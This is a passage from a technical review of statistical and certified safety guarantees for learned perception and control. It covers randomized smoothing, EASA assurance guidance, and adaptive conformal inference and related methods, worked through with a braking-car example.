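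Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, are explicit about this dependence. They bound the difference between a network and the unknown function that it approximates. In the simplest version, both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and agree at the nearest training point except for some bounded noise. From there they can move apart at a rate of at most 2L, so

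error ≤ 2L × (distance to the nearest training point) + noise

Their own method gives tighter bounds, but it still assumes that L is known. They also measured how often the bound fails if L is set too low. With an earlier version of the method, up to 8.2% of errors exceeded the bound. The new version avoided this problem in their tests.

In a simulated control task, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting other agents whose behaviour it didn't know. The new bounds reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%. A safety guarantee whose premises all held would have ruled out collisions, so the bound may have failed in some runs, or the controller may have had no safe action left. The collision rate alone doesn't show which happened.

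The constant in Lai and colleagues' certificates is better justified because it describes only the network. They choose the network's weights, so they can enforce the limit layer by layer, although they report that two older types of layer rely on approximations that can break it. For perception errors, the relevant function also includes the camera, the light and the road, and nobody can enforce a limit on how quickly glare appears.

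Sampling is less of a problem if the proof needs an average instead of a maximum. In randomized smoothing, which Yan and Yin describe, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of this class and p₂ an upper bound on that of any other. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

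R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, R is about 0.64. The two probabilities come from samples, but the program itself draws the noise, so the samples really are independent and the confidence limits are valid. No such limits exist for the steepest slope of an unknown function without a further assumption about it.

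A team can sometimes skip the slope and test the claimed error bound directly on 299 new approaches, as it would after an exact proof.

### Do certificates cover the threats that matter?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness, as researchers currently present it, may provide "more security theater than actual security". One of their reasons is that a certified answer can be wrong, which is also true of the certificate against stickers. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image would receive a certificate for all of them.

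In experiments, researchers such as Lai and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only correct answers, which requires labels. A car on the road can calculate how much the image could change without changing its current answer, but it can't check whether that answer is right or whether someone has already altered the image. Cullen and colleagues point out that altered images can also receive certificates, and that an attacker who sees the certificates learns which changes are too small to work.

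Their other main objection is that the permitted changes may be the wrong ones. A certificate for small pixel changes usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting the image. Suppose a stopped car 40 m away appears 45 pixels wide and 37 pixels high. Shifting it sideways by one pixel, which few people would notice, changes about 75 pixels along its left and right edges. If each changes by half the brightness range, the total change is about 4.3 by the measure that Lai and colleagues use, ten times their largest radius of 0.42.

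Even among pixel changes, robustness depends on how the size of the change is measured. A larger version of Lai and colleagues' network had certificates for 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean distance of 108/255. When an attack could change every colour value by up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 21.0%. The results are consistent because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about four times the certified radius. But someone who knows only that the network is "certified" might expect it to withstand both kinds of change.

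One reply, which Cullen and colleagues discuss, is that partial protection is better than none. Another is that researchers currently develop these methods for technical users, who can read the conditions. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security, but expect the word "guarantee" to lead people to neglect other measures.

The value of a pixel certificate to a control system depends on the threat. For the braking car, it could bound the error that sensor noise adds, although the error bound for clear images would still have to come from data with ground truth. It would help little against the shadows and crossing that caused errors in TaxiNet, because these change large parts of the image. Cullen and colleagues' criticism seems right for such failures, and searching through weather and lighting conditions would be a better use of the team's time.

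### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities don't rely on a single kind of evidence. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of their counterparts in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), lists what it expects under "AI assurance". Applicants should show that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which they designed it. The evidence includes:

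- defined requirements, and verification and validation against them
- robustness testing
- control over how people collect, select and label the data, and over whether the data are representative
- monitoring of performance and control of changes to the system
- a clear link to the aircraft's overall safety assessment

EASA also suggests asking whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper sets no numerical failure rate and prescribes no method of proof. EASA says the effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. A declared domain does help with the 3/n rule, because it defines the conditions from which the random trials must come.

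These expectations are not yet binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, and published a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, which gives guidance, on 3 June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation. The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

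The industry is writing its own standard for the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The European body EUROCAE publishes it as ED-324, and SAE International publishes it as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aerial vehicles and ground equipment.

EUROCAE opened a draft of the standard for comment on 1 August 2025, according to its notice *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, slides from the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and a separate analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

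## What can be guaranteed when every prediction is checked soon after it is made?

The braking car forecasts the camera's next reading and can check each forecast 50 milliseconds later, so it doesn't need stored data that resemble the road. It can start with a rough margin, widen it after a miss and narrow it after a hit. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proves that a simple rule of this kind keeps the share of misses close to a chosen target over a long run, whatever causes the misses.

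### One update per frame

Adaptive conformal inference needs a list of recent forecast errors and a level α(t), which determines how the car reads a margin off that list. Each frame involves three steps:

1. The car forecasts the next reading. Its margin is the error that a share 1 − α(t) of the recent errors don't exceed, so a level of 0.1 gives the 90th percentile. If the forecast is 69 m and the margin is 0.5 m, the predicted set runs from 68.5 m to 69.5 m.
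2. The reading arrives. If it lies outside the set, err(t) is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. The level changes to α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. Suppose rain makes the errors exceed the margin in 30% of frames. If that rate continued, the level would fall from 0.1 to zero in 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. In practice, the margin widens as the level falls, so misses become rarer before then.

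The level can leave the range from 0 to 1, and the proof depends on two conventions for when it does. When the level is below 0, the set must contain every possible reading, so a miss is impossible. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so a hit is impossible.

### Adding up the updates

The level never falls below −γ. It falls only after a miss, which can happen only while the level is at least zero, and a single update changes it by less than γ. By the same reasoning, it never rises above 1 + γ.

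Adding up the updates over T frames gives

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses)

which rearranges to

number of misses − αT = (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ

The left side is the number of misses beyond the target. The right side is bounded because α(T+1) must lie between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.01, there can be at most 0.11/0.01 = 11 more misses than the target and at most 0.91/0.01 = 91 fewer. Gibbs and Candès give a single bound on how far the miss rate can deviate from the target in either direction, which is 91/T in this example.

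After one minute, T is 1,200 and the miss rate is within 7.6 percentage points of the target, so between 2.4% and 17.6%. The separate limit on excess misses is more useful for safety. It allows at most 120 + 11 = 131 misses in the first minute, or 10.9%, and a miss rate of at most 10.02% after an hour.

### What the proof does and doesn't assume

The proof uses only arithmetic and makes no assumption about how the readings arise. The bound therefore holds when rain starts halfway through the drive, and under closed-loop distribution shift. Even an adversary who chooses each reading after seeing the predicted set can't violate the bound. He can cause a miss whenever the set leaves out some possible reading, but after enough misses the level falls below zero and the set contains every possible reading. From then on, he can cause a miss in only about one frame in ten. The bound doesn't limit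 how the misses cluster, or how often the set is too wide to be useful.

The guarantee also holds however inaccurate the forecasting network is, since worse forecasts only lead to wider margins. But the method needs the true value of the relevant quantity after every forecast. Here, each forecast is checked only against the camera's next reading, so the guarantee doesn't supply the bound on distance errors that the braking proof requires.

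Replacing the truth with another model output causes a similar problem. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) studies a robot that switches from its usual controller to a learned safe one when danger seems close. A network scores the safety of an action from camera images. One step later, the method compares this score with a value that the same learned model calculates from the next image. The theorem bounds how often the score was too optimistic relative to that later value, which may also be wrong. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee.

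In the harder simulation, a robot drove among obstacles for 1,000 steps. With a fixed switching threshold, it spent an average of 140 steps in states that the model scored as unsafe. With adaptive thresholds, the average was between 20 and 54, depending on the target miss rate. The robot reached about one goal per run with either method, compared with six when nothing restrained it. The counts of unsafe steps come from the model's learned score, not from actual collisions.

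### The cost of a tight average

A larger step size tightens the bound. With γ = 0.05, the car can have at most 3 excess misses instead of 11. But then three misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below zero, so the margin swings between very narrow and unlimited. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 to test the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. They aimed for 90% coverage and measured it over two-year windows. With a fixed level, coverage dropped far below the target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed within the variation expected by chance. Their main comparison showed four stocks for which the fixed level clearly failed, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined.

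The adjustments have a drawback when conditions don't change. Suppose the car already has an ideal margin, and each new reading independently misses it with probability 10%. Over ten hours, or 720,000 frames, the number of misses has a standard deviation of about 255, so chance alone would often produce far more than 11 excess misses. To stay within the limit, the rule has to move the margin away from its ideal value just to offset chance variation.

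In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) calculate how much of this is unavoidable. They require the miss rate over T steps to stay within κT^(−β) of the target for every possible sequence of data, where κ is a constant and a larger β means a tighter requirement. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size meets this requirement with β = 1. They then assume the data are independent draws from one distribution, and count how often a reading is inside the method's set but outside the set given by an ideal margin, or the reverse.

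If β is at most 1/2, the best method disagrees with the ideal margin in a number of steps proportional to √T. Apart from a constant factor, a method with no long-run requirement does no better, because it must also estimate the margin from data. If β is above 1/2, the number of disagreements grows like T^β. A simple method achieves these rates by using split conformal prediction on all past data and overriding the resulting set only when the next outcome could break the long-run limit. Adaptive conformal inference with a shrinking step size satisfies the same kind of requirement, but its disagreements grow like T^((1+β)/2). For β = 1/2 and ten hours of driving, ignoring constant factors, it disagrees with the ideal margin in about 25,000 frames, compared with about 850 for the simple method.

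To correct for too few misses, the override issues an empty set, which is useless to a car. A car maker presumably cares only about too many misses. Gui and colleagues also consider different limits for too many and too few misses, and their result implies that a limit on excess misses alone keeps the √T rate, however tight that limit is.

### Tuning the decision instead of the margin

Adaptive conformal inference treats all misses alike, although many don't affect what the machine should do. For example, a robot that misjudges a pedestrian walking away from it has no reason to slow down. Conformal Decision Theory, by Lekeufack and colleagues, therefore adjusts the robot's decisions directly.

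A control variable λ sets how aggressive the controller is. Once the truth is known, a loss ℓ(t) between 0 and 1 measures how badly the decision turned out. The update is

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t))

where ε is the acceptable average loss and η is the learning rate. A loss above ε makes the next decision more cautious. If λ is the level α(t) and the loss is err(t), this is adaptive conformal inference again.

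Summing the updates gives a total loss beyond the target of (λ(1) − λ(t+1))/η. The proof still needs a lower limit for λ. For prediction sets, this limit exists because the set can always contain everything, but a physical machine has no such option. For example, a car too close to the vehicle ahead can't restore the gap in one step.

Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the controller is "eventually safe". This means that there is a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens around the machine. Since λ changes by less than η per step, it can fall more than Kη below λ_safe only if it has already spent K steps below λ_safe. But the average loss over those K steps was at most ε, so λ can't have ended lower than it began. It follows that, for t ≥ K,

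average loss over t steps ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

For the car's forecasts, K is 1 and the safe level is zero, so the total excess is 0.1/0.01 + 1 = 11, as before.

With a real machine, K can be much larger than the time it takes to recover. Suppose a car follows another vehicle, a radar measures the gap, and the loss is 1 for each second the gap is too short. The target is 1%, and the car may need four seconds to restore the gap. Four seconds is 1% of 400 seconds, so K must be at least 400. If λ starts 0.3 above λ_safe and η is 0.05, the total excess can be up to 6 + 400 = 406 seconds. The theorem then guarantees that the gap is too short for at most about 12% of the first hour and about 2.1% of the first ten hours.

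Other drivers can also make the eventual safety assumption false. If someone cuts in once a minute and leaves the gap too short for a second, the average loss is at least 1.7% however cautiously the car drives, so the theorem doesn't apply to a 1% target. According to the paper's abstract, the guarantees hold "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever", but eventual safety seems to be such an assumption, except when the decision is a prediction set. The paper acknowledges that a safe setting may not exist and that justifying one takes knowledge of the application.

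### A robot among recorded pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows people on a university campus from above. They added a virtual robot that had to cross a crowded area. Its planner balanced progress towards the goal against distance from people's forecast positions. λ was the weight on distance, so a larger λ meant more caution in this experiment. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. The comparison method used adaptive conformal inference to construct sets around the forecasts, which the planner tried to avoid.

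| Planner | Learning rate | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (no weight on distance) | none | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0 | 27.2 s | yes | 0.08 m | 5.20 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.01 | 26.7 s | yes | 0.80 m | 4.58 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.1 | 24.7 s | yes | 0.79 m | 4.77 m |
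| Conformal Decision Theory | 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
| Conformal Decision Theory | 100 | 17.4 s | no | 1.14 m | 3.79 m |
| Conformal Decision Theory | 500 | 17.3 s | no | 1.12 m | 3.99 m |
| Conformal Decision Theory | 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 1.27 m | 3.60 m |
| Conservative (fixed high weight) | none | never | no | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

With Conformal Decision Theory, the robot collided at a learning rate of 50 but not at the three higher rates. Lekeufack and colleagues explain that at low rates the planner adapts too slowly to people nearby. However, the robot's average distance in the run with the collision was 3.30 m, above the 2 m target. Even the aggressive planner, which ignored people, averaged 4.06 m. Meeting the target therefore didn't prevent collisions, so the lack of collisions in the other three runs is an empirical result and not a guaranteed one.

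These results are also weak evidence, since the table covers one video with one start and one goal. The pedestrians were recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot. In some of the collisions under adaptive conformal inference, the prediction sets had grown so large that the robot had to stop, and a pedestrian then walked into it. Real people would probably have walked around it.

The method seems better suited to tasks where the average is what matters. In another simulation from the same paper, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and at most 5% of its grasps may fail. Each grasp fails with a probability of 20% at full speed and proportionally less at lower speeds, so a quarter of full speed gives a 5% failure rate. The controller isn't given these probabilities, but over 2,000 steps it did as well as one that was. A dropped item does about the same harm whenever it happens, which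 isn't true of coming too close to a pedestrian.

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) combines the same update with control barrier functions. The robot evaluates the barrier condition using forecasts of people's positions and adds λ to it, so a negative λ makes the condition stricter. At regular intervals, the robot's sensor shows where the people went. The loss then measures how much looser the condition was than one based on their true movements.

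In one scene from the Stanford data, a robot without this adaptation was in collision for 14 video frames. With adaptation, the robot had no collisions under the two strictest targets, but it was in collision for 18 frames under the loosest. The average loss was close to its target every time, as the theorem predicts. Even a robot with perfect forecasts and no adaptation was in collision for 13 frames, because it didn't follow its planned velocity exactly. Huriot and Sibai state that their approach doesn't guarantee collision avoidance.

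The method also assumes that some action always satisfies the adjusted condition. In another scene, this assumption failed when the learning rate was above 1. A higher learning rate makes the method respond faster to errors, but it can leave the robot without a permitted action.

### The batch version

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version of their theory for the offline setting. Suppose a team has 99 recorded approaches and accepts an expected loss of 5%. For each recording and each possible λ, it calculates the loss that the car would have suffered. It then chooses the largest λ whose average loss is at most

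ε − (1 − ε)/n

With n = 99 and ε = 5%, this is about 4.04%, or a total loss of 4 over the 99 recordings. Even if the next approach had the maximum loss of 1, the total would be 5 over 100 approaches. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the car may fail in 4 of the 99 recordings. Split conformal prediction also leaves 4 of 99 errors outside the margin when its margin is the 95th smallest error.

The batch theorem bounds the expected loss of the next decision by ε. It requires that the recordings and the next approach be exchangeable and that the loss never fall as λ becomes more aggressive. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses the same technique to design controllers from requirements in ordinary language, adds the condition that the most cautious setting meet the risk limit in every case. Driving may violate the condition on the loss, because a more cautious car brakes earlier and harder and can be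 hit from behind.

The team also has to know what would have happened with other values of λ. A recording shows how a pedestrian reacted to the car as it drove, not how she would have reacted if it had come closer. A simulator can rerun the encounter, but its pedestrians may react differently from real ones. A new policy also changes the distribution of the data, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to correct for this. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the usual choice of λ can leave part of the permitted risk unused, and describes how to use that part.

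The online theorem guarantees nothing about the next decision. If the car has had few losses in the past hour, the bound allows several in the next minute. The batch theorem covers the next decision, but only while exchangeability holds. A team can combine the two by choosing the starting value of λ from recordings and updating it on the road.

### A system that only an online algorithm can identify

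So far, checking predictions during operation has replaced one kind of guarantee with another. In some problems, it makes the difference between success and failure. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, give a small example in which a learner has to find out how a system moves without ever letting it leave a safe region. The state consists of two numbers, and one step changes it as follows:

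(x, y) → (ax + by, cx + dy)

The learner knows that a and d are between 1 and 2, and that b and c are between 0 and 1. It may start the system in any state and observe the next one, but both numbers must stay between 1 and 3. The true values, which the learner doesn't know, are a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1.

An offline algorithm here must choose all its starting states before seeing any results, so each one must be safe for every possible combination of a, b, c and d. In the worst case, the next value of x is 2x + y. This is at most 3 only if x and y are both 1, so (1, 1) is the only permitted starting state. The system then moves to (1, 2), so a + b = 1 and c + d = 2. Given the known ranges, a must be 1 and b must be 0, but c and d could be 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or anything in between. Repeating the experiment gives the same result, so no offline algorithm can identify the system.

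An online algorithm also has to start at (1, 1), but it can use the result to choose its next state. For example, it could now choose (2, 1), which before the first observation could have led to a value of 5, far outside the safe region. The first observation rules this out, because it implies that x will stay at 2 and that y will move to 2c + d = 2 + c, which is between 2 and 3. The system moves to (2, 3), so c and d are both 1, and the algorithm has identified the system in two steps.

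Ahmadi and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 100 random systems with four-dimensional states, where the offline approach can also succeed. They assigned a cost to each starting state, and the online algorithm's average total cost was lower (−1.22, compared with −0.77 for the offline approach). Each step gave the online algorithm more information, so it could safely use lower-cost starting states later on.

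These results concern unknown dynamics, not perception, and they assume the learner observes each state exactly. They don't show that the braking car could identify its camera's errors in the same way, because the car would first need a measurement of the true distance.

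## Can a guarantee about average errors keep a vehicle safe?

A system can reach exactly 90% coverage without a camera. In nine frames out of ten, it predicts a set containing every possible reading, and in the tenth it predicts an empty set. One prediction in ten is wrong whatever the weather, and none of them gives a controller any information. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses methods of this kind to show that perfect long-run coverage doesn't make predictions informative.

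Adaptive conformal inference can come close to this behaviour. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and the step size is 10 instead of 0.01, so that a miss lowers the level by 9 and a hit raises it by 1. If the level starts at 0.1, the set depends on recent errors in only one frame in ten. In the other nine, the level is below 0 or above 1, so the set contains every reading or none. The limit on excess misses is still less than one, compared with 11 for the smaller step size, so a tight limit on the average doesn't show that the predictions are useful.

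### Twelve misses in a row

With a step size of 0.01, the sets are informative, but the misses can cluster. Each miss lowers the level by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Eleven misses in a row lower it from 0.1 to 0.001, and a twelfth is still possible. The twelfth lowers the level to −0.008, so the next set contains every possible reading and a thirteenth miss is impossible. Twelve frames take 0.6 seconds, in which the car travels 12 m at 20 m/s.

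The run of misses can be much longer after a long series of hits. Each hit raises the level by 0.001, so 900 hits in a row, or 45 seconds, bring it from 0.1 to 1. This could happen if the car follows a lorry at a constant distance and every forecast is exactly right. From a level of 1, 111 misses lower it to 0.001, and the 112th takes it below zero. That run lasts 5.6 seconds, during which the car travels 112 m. In general, the longest possible run is the current level divided by γ(1 − α), rounded up.

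These are worst cases, in which every error exceeds the margin even as the margin grows. Misses tend to cluster, because neighbouring frames show the same rain and glare. If misses were independent and had a probability of 10%, a run of 12 would occur less than once in a thousand years of driving. The long-run guarantee also allows such runs to recur. After 12 misses, 108 hits bring the level back to exactly 0.1, so a car that misses 12 frames in a row every six seconds meets the 10% target indefinitely.

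### Why a crash breaks the averaging argument

Suppose the braking car builds its sets around the distance estimate and learns the true distance one frame late. (This assumption keeps the numbers simple. A car with this information could calculate its present distance, since it knows its speed and the obstacle isn't moving.) The car brakes fully as soon as its set contains a distance of 41 m or less. If the set contains the true distance in the frame taken between 41 m and 40 m from the obstacle, the car stops in time. If a run of 12 overestimates begins in that frame, the car may brake 12 m later and hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s (almost 40 km/h). If the run lasts for 112 frames, the car may not brake at all.

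Both crashes are consistent with the theorem, because the rule allows misses now and offsets them by widening the sets to have fewer misses later. That works for forecasts, but careful driving after a crash can't make up for the damage. The rule also reacts only to errors that have already happened, so even a very large step size can't prevent the first one.

Counting crashes instead of misses doesn't help. If the loss is 1 in a frame where the car crashes and 0 in all others, a target of 0.1% permits a crash every 1,000 frames, or every 50 seconds. Limiting crashes to one per 10,000 hours requires a target of about one in 720 million. But the bound by Lekeufack and colleagues has an additive term of at least K, and K is at least 1. Unless the car starts out more cautious than its safe setting, the bound therefore permits one crash at any time, however low the target.

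### A fallback within reach

The theorem for general losses also requires the controller to be "eventually safe", meaning that K cautious steps always bring the average loss down to the target. For the braking car, the cautious action is to brake fully. At 20 m/s, this prevents a crash from 41 m but not from 39 m, so the condition fails unless something always keeps the car in its invariant set, where full braking can still prevent a crash.

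The limit on consecutive misses can ensure this, but the car must brake earlier. Suppose it brakes as soon as its set contains a distance of 53 m or less. Thirteen frames fall between 53 m and 40 m, and at most 12 misses can occur in a row, so at least one of those frames has a set that contains the true distance. The car therefore always brakes before 40 m. After a period with few misses, the threshold would have to be 153 m, but the designer can avoid this by capping the level at 0.1. The limit on excess misses still holds, because a lower level only widens the sets.

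This gives an exact guarantee based on the longest run of misses rather than their average. As a result, the car brakes 12 m early on every approach. It also brakes fully whenever 12 misses in a row have made the set unlimited, even when the road ahead is empty, which a driver behind may not expect. The guarantee still requires the true distance after every frame.

### Weighing misses by their severity

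After a miss, the standard rule lowers the level by the same amount whether the estimate was slightly outside the margin or caused a dangerous situation. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls this "severity-blindness" and multiplies the loss for a miss by 1 + wc, where c measures from 0 to 1 how badly the system violates its safety constraint, and the designer chooses the weight w.

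With w = 100 and a step size of 0.01, a miss with a severity of 0.1 lowers the level by 0.109 instead of 0.009. From a level of 0.1, one such miss makes the next set unlimited. From a level of 1, it takes ten such misses, where it would otherwise take 112. However, a miss that doesn't violate the constraint still lowers the level by only 0.009.

The controller uses a learned model to predict the next state's safety value, which is negative if that state violates the constraint. It permits only actions whose predicted value is at least the current margin. A violation is therefore possible only if the prediction error exceeds the margin, which counts as a miss. Adding up the updates as before shows that the average weighted loss approaches the target α. In the long run, violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps, and their average severity over all steps is at most α/w.

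Wu and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated systems, including a hill-climbing car with changing dynamics. They deliberately rewarded the car for high speed, which tempts the controller to violate the constraint. With w = 100 and 10,000 steps per run, the results were:

| Target α | Violations, standard rule | Violations, cost-aware rule | Average severity, standard rule | Average severity, cost-aware rule | Long-run limit α/w |
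|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.37% | 4.85% | 0.0208 | 0.0041 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | 5.98% | 1.53% | 0.0038 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.30% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

At the 10% target, the cost-aware rule reduced violations by about three quarters, and performance on the task fell by about 7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the cost-aware rule also did better in comparisons over ten random seeds. The car still violated its constraint in 153 of 10,000 steps, which would be unacceptable if a violation meant a collision.

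To prove the limit on severity, Wu and colleagues assume that the severity and the prediction errors are bounded, and that at least one action is permitted in every reachable state. The theorem on violations doesn't list this last assumption, but its proof uses it. They argue that a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering ensures that there is always a permitted action.

If the braking car's safety value is the distance that would remain after a full stop, braking fully keeps the value constant but can't increase it. If the value is 1 m and a few misses raise the margin to 3 m, no action meets the condition, not even emergency braking. If the value is negative, a crash is unavoidable. To always have an action that meets the condition, the car would have to start braking while the value is still above the largest margin it might ever need. The designer would therefore need a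 worst-case error bound again, which the adaptive method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Measuring coverage at each moment

Coverage can also stay too low for a long period even when the average meets the target. If a car's sets have 100% coverage on the dry half of a drive and 80% on the wet half, the average is 90%. Liang and colleagues therefore take the probability at each step that the current set will contain the truth, given all past data, and calculate its absolute difference from the 90% target. The expected sum of these differences is the training-conditional regret.

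On the half-wet drive, the gap is 10 percentage points in every frame. The method that needs no camera has a gap of 10 points in nine frames out of ten and 90 points in the tenth, an average of 18. By this measure it does badly, although its long-run coverage is exactly on target.

Their algorithm, DriftOCP, keeps the margin fixed for a while and checks the share of hits over many recent stretches of data. If the share in any stretch is too far from the target, it restarts calibration. Otherwise it recalibrates at intervals that triple in length. If the distribution changes abruptly N times in T steps, the regret grows like √((N+1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its margin from past errors can do substantially better in the worst case. In simulations with 10,000 steps, DriftOCP did about as well as adaptive conformal inference with the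 best step size for each scenario. That step size differed between scenarios, so an engineer couldn't have known it in advance.

Here again, each data point must be independent of the others, although the distribution may drift. Neighbouring camera frames are not independent. The regret also stays low only if the drift is limited.

Even for independent data, low regret doesn't rule out long runs of misses, because regret is a sum over the whole drive. For an hour of driving with one abrupt change, √((N+1)T) is about 380. Ignoring constants and logarithms, coverage could drop to zero for 420 frames, or 21 seconds, without regret exceeding that total.

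The theorem also uses a very high threshold for detecting a change. After an hour without a change, the algorithm could take about 8,300 consecutive misses, or almost seven minutes, to react. In their simulations, Liang and colleagues used a much lower threshold, which 20 consecutive misses would exceed, but the theorem doesn't cover that threshold.

Correct coverage at each moment does not guarantee an informative set either. Suppose the set contains the first 90 cm of every metre, so 0 to 0.9 m, 1 to 1.9 m and so on. If the reading has a smooth distribution over many metres, the set contains it with about 90% probability in every frame, but barely narrows down where the obstacle is. Liang and colleagues use a finely divided set like this one to explain why one of their optimality results covers only sets made of a limited number of intervals.

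### The price of shorter runs

A stricter limit on the long-run miss rate would shorten the runs of misses. But the limits that Gui and colleagues found to have essentially no downside on independent data still permit very long runs. These limits keep the miss rate within κT^(−β) of the target, with β at most 1/2. With β = 1/2 and κ = 1/2, they permit about 424 misses more than the target rate would give over ten hours of driving. If the miss rate has been exactly on target until then, the next 470 frames, or about 24 seconds, can all be misses. The permitted run also gets longer as the drive goes on, whereas adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has a fixed maximum run length.

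At the other extreme, β = 1 and κ = 1/2 always keep the number of misses within half a miss of the target. With a 10% target, this makes two misses in a row impossible. But the method, which Gui and colleagues prove optimal up to a constant factor, has to override its predictions in nine frames out of ten. In those frames it issues a set containing either every reading or none, just as adaptive conformal inference does with a step size of 10.

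The long-run limit holds for any sequence of data. The guarantee of good coverage at each moment requires independent draws from a single distribution, a stronger condition than DriftOCP's theorem assumes. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep both guarantees when the distribution drifts.

### Limiting a policy before it acts

All of these methods correct a controller after it has made mistakes. Before a new policy takes its first action, *Conformal Policy Control* sets a limit on how far that policy may depart from a safe one. It uses data from the safe policy, including the loss that followed each action.

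Suppose the safe policy chooses at random between three distances at which to start braking. A new policy, trained to lose less time, prefers to brake later. The method multiplies the safe policy's probabilities by a factor b and compares them with those of the new policy. For each action it keeps the smaller number, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With b = 2, this gives:

| Braking distance | Safe policy | New policy | Limited policy |
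|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| 50 m | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| 44 m | 5% | 70% | 25% |

Increasing b moves the limited policy away from the safe policy and closer to the new one. The method starts with a small b and increases it as long as the estimated risk stays within the limit.

The method estimates the risk by reweighting the recorded approaches. The limited policy brakes at 44 m five times as often as the safe one, so each recorded approach with braking at 44 m counts five times. The method also adds an imaginary record with the maximum loss and the largest weight, because the next approach might go wrong. If the largest weight is 5, this record contributes about 5/(n+5) to the estimated risk, where n is the number of recorded approaches. A 1% limit therefore requires about 495 approaches without a failure, compared with 99 if the policy doesn't change.

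For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit α below 50%, the theorem bounds the expected loss of the next action by

α + (1 − α)s

where s is the average relative change in b when one record is replaced by another. If one record typically changes b by 2%, a 1% limit yields a guarantee of only about 3%. The theorem also assumes exact weights. Over several rounds of policy updates these take too long to compute, so the implementation approximates them.

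Several assumptions return in exchange for control from the first action:

- The team must know that the safe policy's risk is within the limit, for example from 299 random approaches without a failure if the limit is 1%.
- The roads, weather and traffic must keep the same distribution. Since braking in one frame changes the next image, the team has to treat a whole approach as one decision.
- It must be possible to calculate how likely each policy is to take each action. Many controllers always take the same action in the same situation, and an action that the safe policy never takes has zero probability in the limited policy, whatever b is. The safe policy must therefore already brake at 44 m now and then.

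The paper's experiments don't involve vehicles. In one, an algorithm chose training data for regression models, with a 20% limit on choices that violated a constraint. In another, a language model designed sequences for a synthetic test problem modelled on biomolecules. The share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80% without the method but stayed under control with it. Limits above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These limits are far too loose for braking, and a limit of 1% would leave much less room to depart from the safe policy.

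This guarantee, like those from split conformal prediction, holds on average over situations, so it doesn't rule out frequent failures on rare foggy nights.

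## What happens when the ground truth comes late, rarely or with errors?

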